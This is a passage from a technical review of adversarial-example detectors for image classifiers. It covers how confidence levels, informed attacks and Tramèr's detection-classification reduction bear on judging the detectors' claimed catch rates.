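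The best single attack on the confidence-calibrated classifier found only about three-fifths of the errors that all the attacks found together, whereas a single attack on the adversarially trained classifier found nearly all of that classifier's errors. Reporting only the best attack would therefore have made the advantage of confidence-calibrated training appear to be more than 28 percentage points instead of 17.

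### BATER at three levels of confidence

Few designers have deliberately varied confidence when testing their own detectors. Li and colleagues did so with BATER, their detector based on a network with random weights. After Athalye and colleagues' results, they tested it on Carlini–Wagner images with kappa at 0, 10 and 20, leaving out images that the classifier still labelled correctly. The table gives catch rates at a 1% false positive rate. The ImageNet subset has 143 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images.

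| Dataset | Kappa = 0 | Kappa = 10 | Kappa = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.4% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 99.8% | 93.9% |
| ImageNet subset | 14.6% | 89.6% | 64.2% |

BATER's catch rate was lowest for low-confidence examples on the two harder datasets, but not on MNIST. On the ImageNet subset, the rate rose steeply between kappa = 0 and kappa = 10 and then fell again, which a test at only two confidence levels would not have shown.

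BATER's detection rate at kappa = 0 on the ImageNet subset also depends heavily on the false positive rate. BATER caught 15% of the images at 1% false positives and 82% at 10%. It had a higher AUC than LID on these images (0.941 against 0.905), but LID caught 40% of them at 1% false positives.

Li and colleagues found that BATER's automatic selection chose different layers for high-confidence examples, and they credit its success partly to choosing the right ones. The results at different kappas therefore come from different configurations of the detector. They show that BATER can separate confident errors from natural images when the designer has examples of those errors, but they don't show how a version built for kappa = 0 would perform at kappa = 20.

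Even with matched training, Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10 to Lu, Chen and Yu, who found that LID's catch rate fell as kappa rose from 0 to 20. The two teams used different networks, and Li and colleagues used a version of the attack that limits the L-infinity distance, so kappa values may not be comparable between the two tests.

### What recent detectors were tested on

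Three detectors from 2025 and 2026 were tested more broadly than most early ones, but none of those tests varied kappa. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Sipper and Lapid, 2025) described U-CAN, which attaches small auxiliary networks to a classifier's layers. *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduced Falcon, a detector for commercial services that needs only their labels and confidence scores. *VoteAlign*, from November 2026, protects CLIP.

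| Detector | Main attacks in the test | Kappa | L-infinity budget | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-CAN (Mizrahi and colleagues) | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 8/255 and 16/255 | Varies, reports F1 |
| Falcon (Shen and colleagues) | Ten, including PGD, AutoAttack and Carlini–Wagner | 1 | 8/255 | 5% |
| *VoteAlign* | PGD, APGD, AutoAttack | Not used | 3/255 | Target of 0.1% |

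Readers can't tell from the names of these attacks how confident the errors were. Changing the budget, as Mizrahi and colleagues did, probably changes the confidence, but it also changes the size of the perturbation.

U-CAN's auxiliary networks learn only from natural images. They rearrange each layer's activations so that images of the same class lie close together and images of different classes lie far apart. An attacked image should then land away from the centre of its predicted class, where an existing detector can find it more easily. Mizrahi and colleagues tested U-CAN on three datasets and three kinds of classifier, and found that it had higher F1 scores than earlier detectors that train without adversarial examples.

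An F1 score depends partly on the proportion of attacked images in the test. A detector that catches 87% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.93 if natural and attacked images are equally common. If there are 100 natural images for each attacked one, its F1 is 0.61.

### Falcon's two signs of an attack

Falcon adds noise to an image and compares the classifier's output before and after. Random noise can spoil the parts of a natural image that determine its label, so Shen and colleagues use the parts of the image that an autoencoder fails to reproduce as the noise pattern. In an attacked image, this pattern should include part of the perturbation. A second network sets the strength of the noise.

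The detector's score is

score = label change + (1 − similarity of the two outputs)

where the label change is 1 if the label differs and 0 if it doesn't. The two parts catch different attacks. On Carlini–Wagner images with kappa at 1, the label change alone had an AUC of 0.94 and the similarity 0.89. On PGD images, the label change had an AUC of 0.85 and the similarity was almost perfect. The combined score reached 0.96 and 0.99.

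Shen and colleagues mention that some attacks produce errors with 99% confidence. Falcon's noise lowers the confidence of these errors without changing their labels. A version of the detector that used only label changes caught 89% of AutoAttack images on ImageNet, compared with 94% for the full detector. This is some evidence on confident errors, but Shen and colleagues don't report catch rates by confidence level.

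Falcon caught 85% to 99% of the images from each of the ten attacks on a ResNet-50, depending on the dataset. Its 5% false positive rate is high for a busy service, though. With 10,000 natural images and 100 attacks, a detector that caught 90% of the attacks would also raise 500 false alarms, so only 15% of its alarms would be real. On six commercial services, Falcon caught 78% to 96% of the attacks, but that test used only 100 original images, so a 5% false positive rate meant five images.

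The detector relies on attacked images being closer to the decision boundary than natural ones. Shen and colleagues estimated these distances for AutoAttack and found this was true for about 95% of images. The pattern was less reliable for adversarial patches, which replace a visible part of the picture. Some patched images tolerated at least as much noise as the originals, and Shen and colleagues suggest that such obvious changes push an image further from the boundary.

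### VoteAlign and the gap on APGD-DLR

*VoteAlign* feeds activations from CLIP into three small detectors trained on PGD images and averages their scores. It flags an image only if the average exceeds a threshold and a separate linear classifier also labels the image adversarial. The threshold is the same for every attack.

The next table compares it with four other detectors. TTP, CSR and Defend-CLIP each alter the image and measure how CLIP's response changes. TTP adds padding around the image, CSR filters out some of its fine or coarse detail, and Defend-CLIP adds different amounts of noise. Among the attacks, PGD-40 is PGD with 40 steps, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD-CE uses the usual cross-entropy loss, while APGD-DLR uses the difference-of-logits ratio.

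| Detector | False positive rate | PGD-40 | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | 0.053% | 13.80% | 0.10% | 53.91% | 0.26% |
| Feature squeezing | 0.079% | 21.46% | 35.75% | 34.77% | 36.56% |
| CSR | 0.099% | 76.55% | 98.79% | 18.55% | 98.99% |
| TTP | 0.089% | 95.56% | 99.77% | 59.08% | 99.64% |
| *VoteAlign* | 0.027% | 99.97% | 100.00% | 99.48% | 100.00% |

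A detector with a false positive rate of 0.027% would raise about three false alarms on 10,000 natural images. If it also caught nearly all of 100 attacks, about 97% of its alarms would be real.

The detectors differ most on APGD-DLR. TTP missed 1,251 of these images and *VoteAlign* missed 16. CSR caught nearly all the APGD-CE images but fewer than a fifth of the APGD-DLR ones, while Defend-CLIP did much better on APGD-DLR. Both attacks had the same budget and used the same original images, so the differences between their results come from the loss function.

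The DLR loss might have produced less confident errors. Once an image has the wrong label, this loss equals

(top logit − true class's logit) / (top logit − third-highest logit)

Suppose the three highest logits belong to wrong classes and are 10, 4 and 2, with the true class at 0. The loss is 10/8, or 1.25, and the margin is 6. If the top three are 5, 4.5 and 4, the loss is 5 and the margin is only 0.5. An attacker can therefore raise the loss by bringing the leading wrong classes closer together, which makes the error less confident. *VoteAlign* doesn't report the margins, so this explanation remains untested. Measuring them on the existing images would be an easy check.

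AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, would not have exposed the problem. It starts with APGD-CE and tries the other attacks only on images that the classifier still labels correctly. CLIP had no defence of its own, so APGD-CE probably fooled it on nearly every image, leaving few for the other attacks. This would explain why each detector's AutoAttack result is so close to its APGD-CE result. Testers need to evaluate a detector on the adversarial images from every attack, even when another attack has already fooled the classifier on the same original image.

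### Scoring several attacks together

*MEAD* (2022) introduced a way to score a detector on several attacks at once. For each original image, the detector succeeds only if it detects every attack on it. If it catches 90% of the images from each of two attacks, its joint score can range from 80% to 90%, depending on how many of the same originals it misses both times. TTP's joint score on APGD-CE and APGD-DLR could be at most about 59%.

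*MEAD* tests detectors against several attacks at once, including some that use three new loss functions, and the detector doesn't know in advance which attacks it will face. Most of the leading detectors did much worse on this test than against one attack at a time, including some trained on adversarial examples and some that weren't.

A tester can apply the same rule to confidence levels by requiring the detector to catch every version of an image, from the one just past the boundary to the one the classifier gets wrong most confidently. ML-LOO's joint score would then be at most 12%, however well it did on confident errors. The catch rate at each level is still worth reporting because a joint score doesn't show where the detector fails. *MEAD* assumes the attacker doesn't know how the detector works, and leaves the harder test, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the detector,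 to future work.

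## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A detector could catch attacks at every confidence level and still fail against an attacker who knows about it. Tests that vary kappa or the budget use images from attacks on the classifier alone, and those images may share other features that the detector relies on. An attacker who has the detector can search for misclassified images that lack those features.

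In the two-feature example, each unit of u added half a unit of v, and with widely separated classes the detector that used both features caught the attack wherever it stopped. But that attacker did not try to control v. An informed attacker would look for a change that raises u and leaves v at zero. At u = 4 and v = 0, the input would be perfectly typical of class B, with a squared distance of 0 and a large margin. Whether such a change exists within the budget depends on the classifier and the detector, so a tester has to search for it.

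### Misclassified and accepted at once

An informed attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector accepts it, so a poorly designed attack can make the detector look better than it is. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can happen when testers combine the two aims into one weighted sum, as they usually do. The search can use up its budget making the image look harmless to the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly. The tester then records a failed attack, although a better use of the same budget might have succeeded.

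Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, although nearly all the designers had already tried informed attacks. Five of the thirteen detect or reject suspicious inputs. One of these has a separate detector for each class, and only the predicted class's detector can reject an image. The designers' attack tried to fool every detector at once, which is harder than necessary. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted only the relevant detector, the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%.

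Another of the five protects speech recognition by checking whether the first part of a recording gets the same transcript on its own as it does within the whole recording. The designers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the change, which suggested that the attack was faulty, because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole recording. The corrected attack always succeeded, and needed a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 when there was no detector.

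No single attack worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Testers therefore have to design an attack for each detector rather than rely on a standard tool.

### Images that imitate natural ones

Roth and colleagues' detector, which measures how logits shift under noise, reportedly caught 99% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at a 1% false positive rate. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, tested it with three attacks, each limited to an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The first targeted only the classifier and aimed for a margin of 50. The second, which Roth and colleagues had proposed as the test for an attacker who knows the detector, searched for misclassifications that persist under noise. The third produced images whose logits, with and without noise, resembled those of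 natural images from the wrong class.

Hosseini and colleagues also trained a small neural network to detect attacks from the same logits. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false positive rate. The detector's noise is measured on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

| Detector | Noise | Classifier-only attack | Noise-resistant attack | Imitation of natural logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
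| Roth and colleagues | 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |
| Neural network | 0.1 | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Neural network | 10 | 99.0% | 92.0% | 0.1% |

A designer who stopped after the second attack could have reported a catch rate of 88% or more against an informed attacker. The detectors did very well on errors pushed towards a large margin but missed nearly all the ones with ordinary logits.

Training a new detector on the imitations raised the catch rate to 62.7%, but repeating the attack against that detector cut it to 1.7%. Hosseini and colleagues then alternated between attacking and retraining, and the final detector caught only 2.9%. They conclude that the logits of natural and adversarial images are not fundamentally distinguishable. That conclusion is broad for a test of one ResNet and one small detector, but the experiment does show that a catch rate on the previous round's attack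 is a poor guide to the catch rate on the next.

Bryniarski and colleagues found similar failures in four detectors that look for quite different things:

- The honeypot defence trains the classifier so that attacks tend to produce activations the detector can recognise.
- Dense layer analysis uses a second network to examine activations.
- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares two classifiers with different boundaries.
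- SPAM measures the differences between neighbouring pixels.

The attack had to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class and also evade the detector, which was set to a 5% false positive rate. The first column of results gives the highest success rate from the original tests.

| Detector | Original tests | New attack, budget of 0.01 | New attack, budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% |
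| Dense layer analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | At most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| SPAM | 3% | 99% | 100% |

At the larger budget, none of the four detectors caught any attacks. Even if the operator had accepted flagging half of all natural images, 62% to 98% of the attacks would still have succeeded. The SPAM result is a little weaker evidence than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a neural network in place of its original classifier, so they tested its pixel statistics but not the exact published system.

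Each of these attacks targeted a particular detector. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) took a more general approach and produced images whose activations follow the same distribution as those of natural images. When the attack imitated natural activations only at the fifth layer of a ResNet-50, a detector that judges 100 images together flagged 3% of batches using that layer's activations, but every batch using the fourteenth layer's. When the attack imitated them at all layers at once, the detector flagged at most 3% of batches at any layer, and 97% of the images still fooled the classifier.

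They then tried the same images on four detectors that judge one image at a time. The table shows the percentage of natural images each detector has to flag to catch 95% of the attacked ones. Random guessing would flag 95% of the natural images.

| Detector | PGD | Imitation at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Density (Feinman and colleagues) | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% |
| Roth and colleagues | 56% | 88% |
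| JTLA | 83% | 90% |

I-Defender models the typical activations of each class, and JTLA compares an image with its nearest natural neighbours at every layer. JTLA did poorly on PGD even when the attacker did not know the detector, although it did well on DDN's low-confidence errors. Roth and colleagues' detector kept a little of its ability in this test, but Hosseini and colleagues had already removed almost all of that ability with an attack designed for the detector, so a general attack can understate a detector's weakness.

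### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

A failed attack never proves that a detector is secure, since a better attack might succeed. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector can be used to build a classifier that is robust to changes half as large. This result helps judge whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible without running an attack.

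The proof treats the detector and its classifier as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust at distance e for a natural image x if it accepts x with the correct label and, for every image within e of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The new classifier receives an image z, which may be an altered version of x, and works as follows:

1. If the system accepts z, return the system's label.
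2. If the system rejects z, search the images within e/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return that image's label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the system is robust at distance e for x, and an attacker has moved x by at most e/2 to produce z. The new classifier must then return the correct label:

1. If the system accepts z, its label is correct, because z is within e of x.
2. If the system rejects z, the search can't come up empty, because x itself is within e/2 of z and the system accepts x.
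3. The search may find some other accepted image, w, instead of x. But w is within e/2 of z, and z is within e/2 of x, so w is within e of x. The system accepts w, so its label must be correct.

The new classifier is therefore robust at e/2 on every natural image where the system was robust at e. A detector that is robust on 90% of images at 8/255 gives a classifier that is robust on at least 90% at 4/255. The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

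Nobody could run this classifier in practice. With a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. A faster search might find an accepted image, but with a neural network it isn't guaranteed to.

Tramèr argues that the result is still informative. The new classifier needs no extra training data, only extra computation when it labels an image. Yet a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. Adversarial training can make a network resist attacks on every CIFAR-10 training image, but the network does much worse on new images. A very robust detector would be less surprising if extra computation during labelling could close this gap, but no one has shown that it can.

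The reduction also works in the other direction. One can turn a classifier that is robust at e/2 into a detector that rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to some image within e/2 of it. Suppose this detector accepts an altered image z that lies within e of x. The image halfway between them is within e/2 of both, so the classifier must give all three the same label, which is the correct one. This detector also rejects natural images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy on natural images may be lower than the original classifier's.

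Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, closely fit the factor of two. One certified classifier was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 4/255, and a separately designed certified detector was robust on 37% at twice that distance, 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### Checking a claim against the best classifiers

To use the reduction, a reader needs the detector's robust accuracy, which few papers report. Tramèr works out a lower limit from the usual figures:

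robust accuracy ≥ 100% − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − classifier's error rate on natural images

JTLA's designers reported 20% false positives and at most 19% missed attacks on CIFAR-10, with a 5% classifier error rate, against informed attacks with an L2 budget of 4. Those rates give a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which implies that a classifier can reach at least 56% at an L2 distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance. JTLA's MNIST claim was even less plausible, because the attack budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

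Tramèr applied the check to fourteen detectors, and twelve implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table shows some of those already discussed.

| Detector and dataset | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID, MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Density and dropout, CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
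| Roth and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as estimates of worst-case performance. Tramèr doesn't dispute that the detectors caught those attacks, but the check shows how implausible the same detection rates would be against every attack within the budget.

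A claim can also pass the check and still be false. The claim for Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two that implied nothing remarkable, yet Hosseini and colleagues reduced the detector's detection rate to 2.2% or less.

Classifiers have improved, so the comparison needs up-to-date figures. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a classifier by Wang and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that this classifier was fifth on the public leaderboard RobustBench and that one by Bartoldson and colleagues was first, so the current best is higher. A detector claimed to be robust at 16/255 should be compared with these classifiers at 8/255.

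### Planting examples that the attack must find

When an attack fails, the tester can't tell whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues test the attack by altering the defence so that a successful adversarial example is certain to exist. If the attack can't find one, it is too weak to support any claim about the original defence.

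For each natural image, the tester keeps the network's earlier layers and trains a new final layer with two classes. One class contains the image and slightly altered copies, and the other contains copies altered as much as the budget allows. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every image in the second group is an adversarial example within the budget. The tester then runs the original attack and counts how often it finds an adversarial example. To pass, the attack must succeed on at least 95% of the images.

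This test needs two versions when the defense includes a detector. In the first, the detector accepts all the planted examples, so the attack has to find an error that gets past it. But a detector built for the original classes may reject very little in the altered problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass. The second version therefore plants examples that the detector flags, and the attack has to find those. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

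Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test. One of them was for a detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. Its designers had used an attack that targeted only the classifier, and this attack scored 26% on the first version of the test and 63% on the second. Zimmermann and colleagues built an attack that scored 99% and reduced the detector's robust accuracy to below 12%.

The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack was sound, but the designers had aimed it away from the classifier's prediction instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the test was too easy because random guessing found the planted examples more than 75% of the time. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a reliable evaluation. An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence, as Bryniarski and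 colleagues' attack on the honeypot detector did. In that case, an even stronger attack may exist.

### Detectors trained on informed attacks

Adversarial training has held up better than other ways of making classifiers robust, so it is a natural method to try on detectors. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) did so in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, with a method called RADAR. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to detect PGD images, then continued training that network on images from one of Bryniarski and colleagues' informed attacks.

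Before the second stage, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on PGD images and usually 0.00 on informed attacks. After RADAR, the AUC on informed attacks was at least 0.94 across six network designs and three datasets. With a budget of 16/255 and a 5% false positive rate, at most 6% of the attacks succeeded, and against most networks none did.

A stronger attack would probably do better. Lapid and colleagues tested the detectors with the attack used in training and a closely related one. The attacks generally became less successful as the budget grew. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success reached as much as 17% at some budgets but was near zero at 16/255. A larger budget permits every image that a smaller one does, so a competent attack can't do worse with it. The attacks must therefore have failed at the larger budget partly because they couldn't find errors that exist.

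Tramèr's check also gives reason to doubt Lapid and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers' natural error rates, the 5% false positives and the attacks' success rates imply a robust accuracy between 81% and 89% at 16/255. If so, a classifier could reach the same robust accuracy at 8/255, where Wang and colleagues' classifier reaches 70.69%. A weak test is a likelier explanation than a major advance in robustness.

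*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports much more modest results for a detector trained in a similar way. Its verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the true label from images designed to mislead both networks. Training uses a signature for each class, which is a set of typical activations, to help make these images resemble the wrong class internally. The detector flags an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's chosen class.

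The table gives the results of informed attacks on the verifier. The last column uses a separate threshold for each class, and these thresholds flagged about 5% of natural images. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 and the L2 budget was 3.

| Dataset and attack | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% | Accepted with class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
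| CIFAR-10, L2 attack | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN, PGD | 24.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| SVHN, L2 attack | 1.6% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10, PGD | 29.0% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| STL-10, L2 attack | 47.2% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

These catch rates are low, but the alternatives did far worse. Against attacks aimed at their scores, a simplified Mahalanobis detector, a low-confidence check and two other detectors caught between 0% and 0.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at a 5% false positive rate. The verifier did better because it was trained on informed attacks. Without that training, its AUC against PGD fell from 0.817 to 0.010 in one comparison. The signatures didn't help detection. A verifier trained without them had a higher AUC on CIFAR-10 (0.832 compared with 0.791), though it was less accurate on natural images.

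The test is stronger than RADAR's in some respects. Vashagh and Razavi-Far included two L-infinity attacks that they hadn't used in training, which gave almost the same results as PGD, and an L2 attack, which exposed a serious weakness. But every attack had to reach one particular wrong class. An attacker satisfied with any wrong class could try all of them and keep whichever example the detector accepted, so the acceptance rates for such an attacker are probably higher.

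The verifier's claim easily passes Tramèr's check because it implies a robust accuracy of only about 30% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Wang and colleagues' classifier correctly labels more than twice that share of images at the same perturbation size without rejecting any, although it is a much larger network. On this evidence, adversarially training the classifier looks like the better protection for an operator who can replace it. The verifier is more useful to an operator who has to keep an existing classifier.

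### When the attacker may not know

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because secrets leak and a defence that depends on one can fail all at once. Almost none of the catch rates in the literature would meet that standard. But many attackers may only run a published attack on a public classifier, and a detector that stops them can be worth having even if an expert could evade it.

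Evasion is harder without access to the network under attack. Kaya and colleagues made their imitations on one ResNet-50 and tried them on another. Only 46% fooled the second classifier, and the detector that tests 100 images together flagged up to 84% of the batches, compared with at most 3% when the attacker had access to the target network. Testing so many attacked images at once is an unusual advantage, so detection might not improve as much for a detector that tests single images.

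The protection lasts only until attackers adapt. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attacked images come from ready-made attacks and 100 from informed attacks. A detector that catches 90% of the first group and none of the second stops 810 attacks, or 81%. If attackers replace half of the ready-made attacks with informed ones, it stops only 405. Attackers are more likely to switch if they can see which images the service rejects, retry easily and gain a lot from one success.

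A detector of this kind therefore suits a service where a missed attack does limited damage and blocking ordinary attacks prevents more harm than the false alarms cause. It is a poor choice as the only safeguard where one missed attack could cause an accident or a large loss. Tramèr and colleagues advise designers to put results in an appendix if the attacks were designed without knowledge of the detector, which makes sense for a paper that claims security. But these results are what matters to an operator who expects only ready-made attacks, and they should cover the full range of confidence levels.
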